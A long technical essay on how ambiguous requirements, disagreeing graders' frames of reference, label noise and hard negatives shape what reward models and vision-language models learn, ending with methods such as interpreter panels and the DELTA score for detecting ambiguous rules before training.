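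The last wrong lesson, that any small change is an error, comes from hard negatives. Suppose that 85% of the captions on contested photographs use the viewer's frame and 15% use the bench's, and that a tool swaps "left" and "right" and marks every swapped caption as wrong. A model that always judges from the viewer's side will prefer the original caption 85% of the time, but a model that can detect the tool's edits will prefer the original every time and have a lower loss. That second model may then reject a correct paraphrase because the paraphrase looks edited. It can only learn to do this if the edits leave some trace, such as an unusual phrase. Swapping "left" and "right" leaves very little trace because both words are equally natural, so clumsier edits are more likely to teach this lesson.

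### Preference pairs and the Borda count

Graders' frames matter in preference pairs too. Siththaranjan and colleagues write the value of an output $a$ as $u(a,z)$, where $z$ is the hidden context, which here is the grader's frame. If $z$ varies between graders, the data show only $p(a,b)$, the share of comparisons in which $a$ beats $b$. They prove that the standard reward-model loss ranks outputs by

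$$BC(a)=\frac{1}{|\mathcal{A}|}\sum_{b\in\mathcal{A}}p(a,b),$$

which is the average probability that $a$ beats the other outputs in the set $\mathcal{A}$. Apart from the scale, this is the Borda count, a voting rule that gives a candidate one point for every rival that a voter ranks below it.

The Borda winner isn't always the majority's favourite. Suppose five graders compare three replies under the instruction "be concise". Three of them apply the standard for a text message, and two apply the standard for a report:

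| Graders | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 (text message) | sentence | paragraph | page |
| 2 (report) | paragraph | page | sentence |

The paragraph gets 7 points because all five graders prefer it to the page and two prefer it to the sentence. The sentence gets 6 points and the page gets 2. The reward model therefore ranks the paragraph first, although three graders put the sentence first. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) uses the same pattern of votes with favourite colours.

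If the page is removed, the sentence beats the paragraph by three votes to two, so the outcome depends on a reply that nobody ranked first. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (2025) shows that it can also depend on how often each reply appears in the comparisons. A developer could change which length the model learns by giving the graders many long replies to compare, even if the instruction and the graders stayed the same. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) adds that the Borda count can favour a widely acceptable second choice over one that a majority strongly prefers, which is another way that training on preference pairs can encourage a model to hedge.

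Comparisons also leave out how much each grader cares. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that helps students apply to college. Most of its users come from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American grant for low-income students. If 80% of users lose 1 point of value from the information and 20% gain 10, including it adds 1.2 points on average but loses four comparisons out of five. The reward model therefore learns to give higher scores to responses that leave it out. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover the average value from comparisons alone, however many there are.

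The Borda theorem assumes unlimited comparisons between randomly chosen pairs and a reward model that can give any score to any output. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (2024) points out that the theorem doesn't carry over to reward models that are linear in a fixed set of features. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) cites a later result that training follows the majority on each pair if only one person labels each comparison, which would make the sentence win in the example above. A developer therefore can't assume that every real reward model applies the Borda count exactly, but the reward model doesn't recover the developer's intended frame in any of these cases.

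Siththaranjan and colleagues also tested a real case of hidden context. Anthropic's public HH-RLHF dataset contains comparisons of chatbot replies. For one half, graders chose the more helpful and honest reply, and for the other half the more harmless one. A reward model trained on both halves together isn't told which question the graders were answering. The researchers gave such models pairs of replies to prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful help, and counted how often the model preferred the harmful reply:

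| Training data | Preferred the harmful reply | Accuracy on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Helpful half | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmless half | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both halves | 25.1% | 68.2% |

The combined model is a compromise that neither set of graders asked for. Some compromise would probably occur even if the model knew which question each grader had answered, because helpfulness and harmlessness can conflict. Comparing it with a model that had this information would show how much of the problem comes from withholding it.

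### Does the variation average out?

If graders' differences are just noise, they can cancel out with enough data, but only under certain conditions. In *Label Noise*, Zhu, Gangrade and colleagues (2024) call a problem immune to noise if, for every input, the best prediction based on the noisy labels is the same as the best prediction based on the correct ones. A learner can then ignore the noise.

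The classic case, which goes back to Angluin and Laird in 1988, is symmetric noise, in which every label has the same chance of being wrong and all the wrong answers are equally likely. With ten categories, this noise is harmless as long as fewer than 90% of the labels are wrong, because the correct answer is still more common than any single wrong one. With two categories, the limit is 50%. If each input has one definite correct label, asymmetric noise is also harmless as long as that label remains more likely than any other for every input. If the correct label is itself probabilistic, only symmetric noise is guaranteed to be harmless.

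For two categories, Zhu and colleagues measure how much useful signal survives at an input $x$ with

$$\mathcal{M}(x)=\max\left\{\frac{\tilde\eta(x)-\frac12}{\eta(x)-\frac12},\,0\right\},$$

where $\eta(x)$ is the probability of "true" under correct labelling and $\tilde\eta(x)$ the probability in the noisy data. If the developer meant the viewer's left, a caption that is correct under A has $\eta=1$ and $\tilde\eta=0.85$, so $\mathcal{M}=0.70$. Learning needs more data but reaches the right answer. If the developer meant the bench's left, then $\eta=0$ and $\mathcal{M}=0$, and more data from the same graders won't help.

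Rad and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about GRPO. They take the rate at which a grader accepts correct answers, subtract the rate at which it accepts incorrect ones, and call the result $J$. When $J$ is positive, their model predicts that incorrect answers die out and that noise affects only how long this takes. When $J$ is negative, the correct answers die out. The running example gives

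$$J=0.85-0.15=0.70 \quad\text{if the developer meant A,}\qquad J=0.15-0.85=-0.70 \quad\text{if B.}$$

The same graders give the same verdicts in both cases. The claim that noise only slows learning is true in only one of them, and the developer can't tell which from the verdicts.

Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that a reward model trained on preference pairs ranks outputs by their average value if the hidden context adds the same kind of random variation, independently, to each output's value. A grader who is sometimes tired or distracted might come close to meeting this condition, but one who uses the bench's frame doesn't, because that frame raises the value of every "right" answer and lowers the value of every "left" one.

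So variation in frames is harmless when the developer's intended reading has the majority on every kind of contested case, the model can't predict or influence which frame a grader will use, and there are enough independent verdicts. "Left" in English captions of pictures may come close to meeting these conditions. The first is the easiest to overlook. Suppose that 80% of contested photographs contain no people, and graders use the viewer's frame on 95% of these. On the 20% that do contain people, they use it only 45% of the time. The overall share is again 85%, which looks safe, but a developer who wanted the viewer's frame throughout would get the opposite on a fifth of the photographs. Zhu and colleagues show that if the majority label is wrong on a share $\epsilon$ of inputs, then in the worst case no method that has only the noisy labels can get its extra error below $\epsilon/2$ on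 a two-category task. Simply ignoring the noise leads to an extra error of at most about $\epsilon$ once there is plenty of data.

A single AI grader completely fails the condition that verdicts be independent. If it always uses the viewer's frame, a million verdicts contain no more information about the frame than one. Immunity is also a property of the best possible prediction, which a particular model might not reach. *Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption* (2016) cites a 2008 result by Long and Servedio in which even symmetric noise left some simple classifiers no better than guessing. Zhu and colleagues note that large neural networks often memorise noisy labels instead of averaging over them.

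All of these theorems assume that each case has a correct label, which noise has corrupted. A contested case has no correct label until somebody decides which reading of the requirement applies, so averaging over graders can recover only what most of them took it to mean. The disagreement does little harm if the developer would accept that reading, as long as most graders share it for each kind of case and the model doesn't find a shortcut. But if the developer meant something else, the model will learn the wrong reading, and will learn it more thoroughly with more data.

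## Experiments on enforcing disputed or mislabelled distinctions

People who say that an ambiguous requirement "destabilises" training could mean three things. The optimisation may become erratic, so that performance collapses partway through a run, or runs that differ only in their random seed end with very different results. Training may run smoothly but produce a less accurate model. Or the model may learn an unintended rule that works on data like its training data but fails elsewhere. A developer would probably see erratic optimisation in the training curves and lower accuracy in an ordinary test, but a wrong rule can go unnoticed in both.

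None of the studies described here varies frame ambiguity alone. Doing so would require training the same model several times on the same photographs and changing only the labels on the contested ones. In the first run, all the labels would follow the viewer's frame. In the second, they would come from graders who use different frames. In the third, they would follow the viewer's frame, except that some would be flipped at random, in the same proportion as the labels that depart from that frame in the second run. A difference between the second and third runs would be due to frames rather than to inconsistent labels in general. The closest experiment so far is Liu and colleagues' small one with frame labels, which did not control for the extra training. Other researchers have varied the wording of captions, the share of wrong labels, or how closely the right and wrong answers resemble each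 other, so their results bear on parts of the argument.

### Learning that every edit is an error

The calculations suggested that hard negatives could teach a model to treat any small change as a mistake. Kamath, Hsieh and colleagues (2024) tested versions of CLIP for this in *The Hard Positive Truth about Vision-Language Compositionality*. (This is not the Kamath who studied grammatical scope.) They added hard positives, which are slightly reworded captions that are still correct, to existing tests. For a photograph of brown grass, the original caption is "brown grass", the hard negative is "blue grass" and the hard positive is "chestnut grass".

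The older tests asked only whether a model scored the original caption above the hard negative. In the new one, the original and the hard positive both have to beat it. The results for captions with a replaced word or phrase include DAC-LLM, an earlier model that other researchers had tuned on hard negatives and machine-written captions:

| Model | Original beats hard negative | Original and hard positive both beat it | Exactly one of them beats it |
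|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, no extra training | 61.6% | 46.8% | 23.2% |
| DAC-LLM | 87.6% | 48.9% | 40.1% |
| CLIP tuned on hard negatives | 73.9% | 55.7% | 21.0% |
| CLIP tuned on hard negatives and hard positives | 69.0% | 58.0% | 16.9% |
| Guessing | 50.0% | 33.3% | 33.3% |

DAC-LLM scores 38.7 points lower on the new test than on the old one, but this gap compares two tests of the same model, so it doesn't measure the damage done by training. The new test is harder, and even random guessing would score about 17 points lower on it. DAC-LLM still does slightly better on it than the CLIP model it started from. The last column is better evidence of damage, because DAC-LLM treats two correct captions differently in 40.1% of cases, compared with 23.2% for the original CLIP. On average, DAC-LLM even scored hard positives slightly lower (0.131) than hard negatives (0.134).

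Kamath and colleagues' explanation, which matches those calculations, is that every altered caption in the training data was wrong, so the models only had to detect edits. But some models tuned on hard negatives were slightly less brittle than the original CLIP when the test replaced words, and the models differed little when it swapped whole phrases.

To reduce this brittleness, the researchers had Llama 2, a language model, write a hard positive for each of 591,753 training captions. Training on both kinds of altered caption reduced brittleness from 21.0% to 16.9% and raised accuracy on the harder test by 2.3 points, but lowered accuracy on the older test by about five points. Both kinds were necessary. With hard positives alone, the model learned to make the opposite error, treating every edit as irrelevant, and its accuracy on the harder test was only 49.8%. The hard positives also had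 to match the type of edit being tested, since those that swapped phrases helped little with replaced words. In SVLC, an earlier method, adding looser paraphrases barely changed accuracy on the harder test for replaced words (44.5% without them and 45.0% with them).

This wrong generalisation arose mainly from a lack of harmless changes in the training data, rather than from ambiguity or label error. People ranked the three captions correctly 97% of the time for replaced words and 100% of the time for swapped phrases, so hardly any of these cases were contested. A developer who sees a model reject correct paraphrases therefore can't conclude that the requirement was ambiguous.

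### Left and right in a single frame

Contrastive models can handle left and right badly even when the frame is fixed, which suggests that unstated frames aren't the main reason they do. In *Discarded or Unreachable?*, Mostajabdaveh and Zhou (2026) trained 24 small CLIP models from scratch on 373,528 images, using the viewer's left and right throughout. They varied the share of captions that stated a true spatial relation, up to 100%. Average accuracy on left and right was 50.0%, the same as guessing, and it didn't rise with that share.

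The researchers also put each example's exact left/right counterpart in the same training batch, which should make the distinction hard to ignore. Accuracy was between 47.1% and 52.9% in three runs, compared with 39.8% to 48.5% without the counterparts. Before training, they had decided to count anything up to 55% as no effect. They also trained an existing CLIP model further, with three methods and 256,000 pairs, and accuracy was between 48.5% and 51.5%.

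Labels weren't the obstacle either. When Mostajabdaveh and Zhou made half the captions false, they couldn't distinguish the results from those with true captions. The model wasn't learning the distinction anyway, so wrong labels could do little harm, and the result doesn't show that label errors are harmless in general.

The problem seems to be how these models compare text with images. In ten existing models, a simple classifier could tell left from right using part of the image's numerical representation, with 77% to 99% accuracy, at least for clean photographs of two objects. But the representations of "left" and "right" captions were almost identical. Their cosine similarity, which is 1 for two vectors pointing the same way, was 0.987 even in models trained entirely on captions with spatial relations. Mostajabdaveh and Zhou explain that people use the two words in nearly the same contexts,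 and that the contrastive loss never requires the model to separate them.

Neau (2026), in *RelateAnything*, found the same problem in another text encoder, which gave "to the left of" and "to the right of" a similarity of 0.99, higher than its average of 0.96 for pairs of synonyms. Neau trained a new encoder to push known opposites apart, which reduced their average similarity from 0.92 to 0.09. Mostajabdaveh and Zhou instead calculated the objects' positions from the image features that the model later compresses into a single vector. On a collection of about 118,000 images, this raised left/right accuracy from 51–53% to 81–96% without any training.

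Contrastive training can teach left and right in some conditions. Yamamoto, Noguchi and Tanizawa (2026), in *Left-Right Symmetry Breaking in CLIP-style Vision-Language Models*, trained small models on images that were each a row of ten pixels, with one pixel per object. The models learned captions of the form "X is on the left of Y" and applied them to pairs of objects they had never seen together. Increasing the variety of objects helped much more than increasing the variety of positions. Nothing in a row of pixels has a front, so these captions have only one possible frame of reference.

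Other studies found positive results with richer images. Mostajabdaveh and Zhou cite earlier work in which training on synthetic pictures and their left/right swaps raised accuracy from 49% to 56–57%, and Rösch and colleagues' hard negatives produced a much larger gain on location words. The null result doesn't refute these findings, because the models, data and tests all differ. But that failure to learn the distinction at all occurred with a fixed frame and true captions, so neither ambiguity nor label error caused it. Poor left/right performance is therefore weak evidence that a model's training captions were ambiguous.

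### Correct answers that nobody wrote down

A training set can also mislead a model by leaving out true statements. Neau trained a model to name the relation between two objects in a picture, using a vocabulary of 19,103 phrases. An annotator who writes that a man is "riding" a horse won't usually add that the man is also "sitting on" it. Neau argues that the model learns to suppress correct answers if training treats every unwritten phrase as false.

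The remedy is to estimate how likely an unwritten phrase is to be true and reduce its penalty accordingly. Let $p$ be the phrase that the annotator wrote, $q$ another phrase, $\ell_q$ the model's score for $q$, and $\hat P(q\mid p)$ the estimated probability that $q$ is true when $p$ is. In the part of the contrastive loss that contains the negatives, Neau replaces $\ell_q$ with

$$\ell_q+\log\left(1-\hat P(q\mid p)\right).$$

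The loss exponentiates these scores, so if there is a 90% chance that a man riding a horse is also sitting on it, "sitting on" counts only a tenth as much as an ordinary negative. Neau estimated the probabilities partly from 706,000 pairs of objects that annotators had described with more than one phrase.

The missing phrases are label errors under the definition used here, because "sitting on" is true of the rider in every reasonable frame. The remedy deliberately excludes directional opposites, which always receive the full penalty, because the model has to learn to tell "above" from "below". In the bench photograph, if the annotator used the bench's frame and wrote "to the right of", the model would be penalised in full for "to the left of", even when a viewer thinks the plant is on the left.

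Neau's method for building the main training set would prevent some of these conflicts. An AI model wrote the relations, and a program checked them against the objects' positions in the image. When "left" or "right" didn't match, the program kept the phrase and swapped the two objects. For example, it would change "the plant is to the right of the bench" to "the bench is to the right of the plant", which is true from the viewer's side. This makes the labels consistent, but it also treats an annotator as mistaken for reasonably judging left and right by the way the bench faces.

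### A model trained on its own failures

Qi and Wang (2026) make the most direct comparison between wrong labels and ambiguous ones in *When Repair Accuracy Misleads*. They generated 2.5 million pairs of yes/no questions from the annotations of two public image collections. The questions in each pair differ in one detail and have opposite answers. Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct, an open vision-language model, got at least one question wrong in 22.2% of the pairs and in 53.7% of the pairs about spatial relations. The obvious next step is to train the model on the pairs it failed.

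One of the researchers first checked 100 of these failures by hand. Only 45 were clearly the model's mistakes, while 37 had wrong stored answers and 18 were ambiguous. Wrong labels were about twice as common as ambiguous cases, although the exact numbers depend on one person's judgement and a small sample.

Qi and Wang then used three AI models as judges. Each judge answered the questions from the image without seeing the stored answers, and a pair stayed in the training set only if the majority agreed with both stored answers. About a third of the pairs survived. The researchers trained one version of the model on 12,000 of these verified pairs and another on 12,000 unverified ones, then tested both on pairs that a person had labelled independently. A pair counts as correct only if both answers are right:

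| Type of question | Before training | Unverified pairs | Verified pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attributes, such as colour | 88.0% | 81.6% | 90.3% |
| Counting | 98.0% | 98.7% | 98.8% |
| Negation | 88.7% | 37.8% | 79.7% |
| Whether an object is present | 95.9% | 90.0% | 96.6% |
| Spatial relations | 66.7% | 96.2% | 96.8% |
| All | 87.4% | 80.8% | 92.4% |

Unverified training therefore left the model less accurate than before. Most of the loss was on questions with a negation, especially those about an object that isn't in the picture, where accuracy fell from 88.0% to 4.0%. On negated questions among the held-out failures, the model did slightly better with a black image than with the real one, which suggests that it had wrongly generalised to answering from the wording alone. The public benchmarks that the researchers used during development didn't reveal the problem, as the two versions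 scored within 0.7 points of each other on each one reported.

Wrong labels are the more likely cause, but the experiment doesn't separate their effect from that of ambiguous pairs. In the hand-checked sample, the judges rejected 36 of the 37 wrong labels and 14 of the 18 ambiguous pairs, so verification removed most of both. Of the 3,202 pairs in the unverified training set that the judges had also seen, they contradicted the stored answer in 62% and found 9% ambiguous. This split is uncertain, because in the hand-checked sample they had classified 10 of the researcher's 18 ambiguous pairs as wrong labels.

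Even with verified labels, accuracy on negation fell by nine points. The loss was again entirely in questions about absent objects, which made up only 6.1% of the negation pairs in training. Selecting pairs the model had failed made little difference. A version trained on verified pairs chosen regardless of whether the model had failed them scored 92.0% on the same test, compared with 92.4% for the version trained on its failures.

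The spatial questions are especially relevant because they state a frame, as in "In the image, is there a car above a skateboard?" Accuracy on them rose from 66.7% to 96.8%, but there are several reasons not to credit the words "in the image":

- Qi and Wang didn't train a version without the phrase, and the model had already seen it when it scored 66.7%.
- Most of the gain was on "above" and "below", where accuracy rose from 42.9% to 95.6%. Accuracy on "left" and "right" was already 91.8% and rose to 98.1%.
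- The test left out most of the difficult cases. Of 372 spatial pairs, the person who labelled them couldn't answer 153 from the image and gave the same answer to both questions in another 68.

Still, the unverified version improved almost as much on spatial questions as the verified one, plausibly because the correct labels for these questions were consistent with each other and the wrong ones were not. This is a guess, since the researchers didn't vary the errors within one type of question.

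The improvement also came with a side effect. On a separate set of photographs showing one object under another, Qi and Wang asked whether the first object was under the second and whether it was on it. The original model answered both questions correctly for 84.5% of the photographs, and the verified version for only 26.4%. The verified version usually answered yes to both questions, though only "under" was correct. Yet it picked the right caption for every photograph when given four to choose from. So even a stated frame and mostly correct labels can teach a rule that fails on a related word.

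Results were also erratic on questions that require comparing two images. Training on the verified pairs, mixed with general examples meant to preserve old skills, reduced accuracy on one such test from 74.3% to 49.6%. Training on the general examples alone reduced it to 48.4%, so the pairs did not cause the drop. Adding two-image examples improved accuracy in all five runs, but the gain ranged from 2.6 to 28.9 points depending on the random seed, so a developer who tried only the best seed would have thought the problem solved.

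### When a reward model disagrees with its graders

Graders often disagree about which reply is better, so preference data should be a good place to look for the effects of ambiguity. In *SEAL*, Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues (2024) examined a small open reward model before and after training on Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset, which has 160,800 pairs of chatbot conversations. The model agreed with the human choice on 57% of pairs before training and 74% after. It still preferred the rejected reply in 26% of the pairs it had trained on. In 8% of all pairs, it had agreed with the human before training but no longer did.

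Revel and colleagues then had GPT-4 Turbo judge which replies were helpful and which were harmless. Its judgements matched the human choice on 86% of the pairs that the reward model got right both before and after training, but on only 34% of those the reward model got wrong both times. The researchers conclude that ambiguous or noisy entries in the dataset are partly responsible for the reward model's errors.

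This is reasonable, but two models can also agree because they share a bias. In addition, the graders for this dataset, which Siththaranjan and colleagues used as their example of hidden context, compared replies for helpfulness in one part of the data and for harmfulness in the other. Revel and colleagues applied a single order of priority between the two qualities throughout, so some of the apparent errors may be correct for the question the graders were asked. That would be a real effect of an unstated frame, but nobody has measured how large it is here.

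The study also doesn't show that training went wrong. The 26% doesn't separate cases where the reward model ignored a mistaken label, as the developer would want, from cases where it ignored a minority's reasonable reading, which the developer wouldn't want. To find out whether ambiguity matters, someone would have to clarify the instructions for some pairs, collect new labels and retrain the model.

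### Reinforcement learning on wrong answers

Researchers have tested wrong labels more directly in reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program compares the model's answer with a stored one. Some results suggest that wrong answers hardly matter. According to *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Zhu and Kang, 2026), Shao and colleagues reported in 2025 that a model trained entirely on incorrect answers came within 5% of one trained on correct answers on MATH-500, a set of maths problems. Lv and colleagues found in the same year that a model still improved a great deal when they flipped 40% of the rewards at random.

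Zhu and Kang checked 20 of the supposedly incorrect answers from the first study and found that eight were correct. Some problems had several valid answers, but the dataset recorded only one. In other cases, the checking program didn't recognise the recorded answer when it was written in a different format. After a fuller check with AI models and people, Zhu and Kang removed 16.4% of the data and repeated the experiment with Qwen2.5-Math-7B and GRPO.

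This time, training on incorrect answers gave results 8.5% to 10% worse than training on correct ones, depending on the benchmark. It did no better than rewarding the model only for using the required answer format. The loss grew from 1.5% when a tenth of the answers were wrong to 9.8% when all of them were. Five algorithms meant to cope better with such errors didn't make up the difference when half the answers were wrong.

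The earlier findings are still partly right. A 1.5% loss is fairly small for a dataset in which one answer in ten is wrong, and the model trained only on wrong answers outperformed the original model when each had one attempt per problem. With several attempts, it did worse than the original by up to 6.1%. So the model became better at producing an acceptable answer on the first attempt, partly by learning the format, but it could solve a narrower range of problems.

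Simple arithmetic also explains the results with random flips. If 40% of rewards are flipped, a correct answer still passes 60% of the time and an incorrect one 40% of the time. In Rad and colleagues' terms, $J=0.60-0.40=0.20$, which is positive, so training still favours correct answers, but more slowly. A wrong answer stored in the dataset has a different effect, because the checking program rejects the correct answer to that problem every time. Zhu and Kang object to the random-flip experiments because real checking programs usually give the same verdict each time.

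In contested cases, sending each output to a different grader could make verdicts on the same answer vary, as random flips do. If one grader always uses a frame that the developer didn't intend, the effect could be more like that of a wrong stored answer. It isn't clear which is worse in practice.

To a developer watching only the reward, training on wrong answers would also have looked better than training on correct ones. The model's average reward was 149% higher because the wrong answers came from the original model, which already tended to produce them. It also became more confident sooner, and its responses got shorter. The same could happen with a frame of reference if graders' habits match those of the starting model, as they may with "left" in image coordinates.

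Replacing the stored answers with random numbers did cause a collapse. In Zhu and Kang's experiment, the model ended up 6.7% to 27.8% worse than before training, and they stopped after two passes through the data because trial runs had broken down at about that point. This is the clearest example of instability in the strict sense in these experiments. But random numbers are unrelated to the problem, unlike disputed readings of a requirement, which are at least reasonable.

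The study comes closest to real ambiguity in an experiment with BIRD, a dataset of English questions paired with database queries that answer them. Zhu and Kang checked 600 examples and corrected the errors they found in 372. Models trained on the original examples were 5.7% to 12.1% less accurate than models trained on the corrected ones. This held for all five starting models, the largest with 685 billion parameters.

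Zhu and Kang attribute errors in such datasets partly to the ambiguity of natural language, but they didn't count ambiguous questions separately. Suppose a question asks for a shop's "top customers". One query might rank them by number of orders and another by how much they spent. If the stored query ranks them by orders, changing it to rank them by spending chooses one reasonable reading over another more than it removes an error. Training on corrected examples could then help partly because the corrected test reflects the same choices. To find out, someone would have to separate the questions with two reasonable readings from those whose queries are simply wrong.

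### Penalising an answer that is almost right

Penalties can cause problems even when the grader is right. *On the Effect of Negative Gradient in Group Relative Deep Reinforcement Optimization* tests this on small language models, one mathematics problem at a time. The researchers had a model write eight answers, applied a single GRPO update, and measured how much more likely the correct answers had become. They then reset the model and repeated the update without the penalties for incorrect answers.

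For many problems, the likelihood of correct answers rose several times as much without the penalties as with them. With the penalties, some correct answers became less likely. The smallest gains came when the incorrect answers were nearly right, or when they reached the right result but didn't present it in the expected format. In these cases, most of the steps in the penalised answer also appear in the correct ones, and the penalty applies to every step, including the shared ones.

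A model trained on the full dataset without any penalties scored 1.3% lower on average than one trained with ordinary GRPO. The researchers instead reduced the penalty on the parts of an incorrect answer that most resemble the correct ones. This improved results on mathematics benchmarks for models of 0.5 to 3 billion parameters.

A similar effect, known as likelihood displacement, occurs in direct preference optimisation. The loss falls as the gap between the log-probabilities of the chosen and rejected outputs grows, and the gap can grow while both outputs become less likely. Suppose the log-probabilities start at −10 and −12 and end at −11 and −15. The gap has grown from 2 to 4, so the loss has fallen, but the chosen output is only 37% as likely as it was.

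*TAB-PO* (Fodeh, Ma and colleagues, 2026) examines this problem in models that extract information from text into a fixed format. The chosen and rejected outputs may be identical except for one label, such as the type of an entity. Much of the signal in standard training then comes from words and punctuation that don't affect whether the output is correct, and training can make the correct label less likely if the model was already unsure of it. The paper's method adds a supervised loss for the parts of the correct output that the model gives low probability. On a dataset of scientific abstracts, this raised the scores for labels and relations by a relative 11.59% over supervised training alone, and it beat the strongest variants of direct preference optimisation in every comparison.

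In these two studies, the penalties interfere with learning in a way that resembles erratic optimisation, but neither ambiguity nor label error is needed to explain it. Contested cases are still likely to produce this kind of pair, such as two descriptions that are identical except that one says "left" and the other says "right". If graders reject one of them, the penalty may also weaken the parts that are correct in both.

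Better training methods wouldn't settle which description should be used. Fodeh and colleagues took 40% of their preference pairs from ambiguity patterns that experts had identified while reviewing annotations. The experts decided which label was correct, and the alternative became the rejected output. This works well if the experts resolved a real confusion, but if both labels were reasonable and the experts merely preferred one, the method would also teach that preference more effectively.

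## Finding ambiguous requirements before training

In Fodeh and colleagues' study, experts found confusing labels by reviewing existing annotations. A developer can look for contested cases earlier, before they affect any penalty, by giving several readers the same rule and outputs and seeing where their verdicts differ. The readers can be people or language models, and together they form an interpreter panel.

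### How to run a panel

The developer first writes down the rule exactly as the graders will receive it. Suppose a university's rule is "students cannot use AI for their homework", an example from *A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text* (Dong, Thorburn and colleagues, 2026). The test must also leave out anything the rule's author meant but didn't write.

The next step is to choose cases that are hard to judge. A hundred essays written entirely by a chatbot would all get unanimous verdicts, so they wouldn't reveal any ambiguity. A student who uses AI to quiz herself on the course material is a better test. To find such cases, Dong and colleagues took two policies on the same subject and asked GPT-5, an OpenAI model, for situations that comply with one and violate the other. The alternative is to sample real conversations, which are worse at uncovering disputes than invented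 cases but show how often disputes occur in practice.

Each panel member then judges every case alone. Simulated members need preparation, because Dong and colleagues found that a model told only to play a certain person gave a narrow range of answers. They created pairs of opposed identities, such as a university administrator and a student activist, and had the model write a paragraph about each identity's values and concerns before it judged any cases.

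Finally, the developer measures the disagreement on each case and reads the cases where readers disagree most. The reading is easy to skip, but a high score only shows that readers differ. Reading the cases can reveal why, for example that one reader took "homework" to mean the work a student hands in and another took it to include revision.

### Two measures of disagreement

Let $x$ be the share of the panel that says an output satisfies the rule. Shannon entropy, which comes from information theory, measures the disagreement in bits:

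$$H=-x\log_2 x-(1-x)\log_2(1-x).$$

Dong and colleagues propose a score called DELTA, which for a single case is

$$d=4x(1-x).$$

If two verdicts are drawn at random from the panel, they conflict with probability $2x(1-x)$. This is at most one half, so doubling it gives a score between 0 and 1. Five judges can split in three ways:

| Split | Entropy (bits) | DELTA |
|---|---|---|
| 3–2 | 0.97 | 0.96 |
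| 4–1 | 0.72 | 0.64 |
| 5–0 | 0 | 0 |

For a 3–2 split, the entropy is $0.6\times0.737+0.4\times1.322\approx0.97$, and the DELTA score is $4\times0.6\times0.4=0.96$. The two measures always rank individual cases in the same order, so it hardly matters which one a developer uses for ranking. Averaging over cases matters more because it can hide disagreement. If the judges split 3–2 on a tenth of the cases and agree on the rest, the average entropy is only about 0.10.

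DELTA's real advantage is that it separates two sources of disagreement. Each rater answers two questions, whether the policy permits the case and whether it prohibits it. A rater who answers "yes" and "no" gets a value $x_k$ of 1, and one who answers "no" and "yes" gets 0. Someone who thinks that the homework rule neither permits nor prohibits the self-quiz answers "no" twice and gets 0.5. With $\ell$ raters, and $s^2$ as the variance of their values, the score becomes

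$$d=\underbrace{\frac{4}{\ell}\sum_k x_k(1-x_k)}_{\text{indecision}}+\underbrace{4s^2}_{\text{differences between raters}}.$$

Suppose three raters are sure that the rule allows the self-quiz, one is sure that it doesn't, and one is undecided. The average value is 0.7, so the score is $4\times0.7\times0.3=0.84$. The undecided rater accounts for 0.20 of this, and the differences between raters account for 0.64.

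The split matters because very different panels can get the same total. The score is 1 if every rater is undecided, and also 1 if half are sure of "yes" and half are sure of "no", but only the first score comes from indecision. A rule that leaves every rater undecided may not address the case, and would then need a sentence about what it covers. A developer looking for unstated frames should start with the rules that divide confident raters, because those have two competing readings, though an undecided rater may also have noticed both.

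### Do the scores match human disagreement?

To check their simulated raters against people, Dong and colleagues wrote 20 university policies on speech. Some were vague ("The university affirms its commitment to truth") and others were close to legal tests for threats or incitement. They applied each policy to 20 real campus controversies, including one in which a mathematics instructor added the word "nonviolently" to a compulsory oath. Thirty people judged each policy, with equal numbers of Democrats, Republicans and independents.

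The simulated panel's ranking of the policies agreed moderately with the human panel's, with a Spearman correlation of 0.48, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relationship. The test covered one subject and only 20 policies. The simulated panel still did much better than the shortcuts the researchers tried. A score based on how concrete a policy's words are had almost no relationship to human disagreement, and asking a model to rate the policy's ambiguity directly did only slightly better.

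Direct ratings can even rank clearer policies as more ambiguous. Dong and colleagues built a set of policies about an Australian referendum in which the vague-sounding ones produced agreement and the precise-sounding ones contained a contested term. The model rated the vague-sounding policies as more ambiguous, nearly reversing DELTA's ranking. Because the researchers designed the set to expose this weakness, it shows that direct ratings can fail badly but doesn't show how often they do.

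A panel doesn't have to be large. On the campus policies, 10 simulated raters and 10 cases produced almost the same ranking as the full 30 raters and 20 cases, with an average correlation of 0.87. But this only tests whether a smaller sample agrees with a larger one from the same pool. If the whole pool lacks some point of view, the ranking can still be wrong even when it is stable.

There is some evidence that ambiguity scores predict real disputes. Dong and colleagues cite work by Hall and Paschal on prediction markets, where people bet on future events and the wording of the contract decides who gets paid. A language model used a custom rubric to score each contract for clarity. The scores distinguished contracts that people later disputed from the rest with an accuracy measure of about 0.75, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

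### Fifty-six rules from Claude's constitution

In *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence*, He, Nadeem and colleagues (2025) report the most detailed panel study of rules for AI. They rewrote 56 principles from the 2023 constitution for Claude, Anthropic's language model, into rules such as "Your response must demonstrate caution and conservative judgment". In the training method that uses such constitutions, a model evaluates replies against the principles, and its evaluations become the training signal. A disputed principle can therefore directly affect the trained model's weights.

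The panel consisted of five open models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families. Each labelled replies in real chatbot conversations as compliant or non-compliant with each rule. For 20 of the 56 rules, at least one model disagreed with the others in more than half the conversations.

Ordinary mistakes could account for a good part of this result, because one dissenter out of five is enough to break agreement. If every reply had a correct verdict and each judge independently got it wrong 13% of the time, the panel would fail to agree in half of all cases ($1-0.87^5-0.13^5\approx0.50$).

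They can't easily account for the most disputed rule, which says that a response must "clearly recognize a right to universal equality" and fair treatment. The models disagreed about it in 94% of conversations, with an average entropy of 0.81. Five coin tosses would also differ 94% of the time, with an average entropy of 0.83. Yet at least one of these models judged it consistently. When He and colleagues gave the same Qwen model 12 different methods for interpreting the rule, its average entropy across them never exceeded 0.029, the lowest figure for any of the 56 rules.

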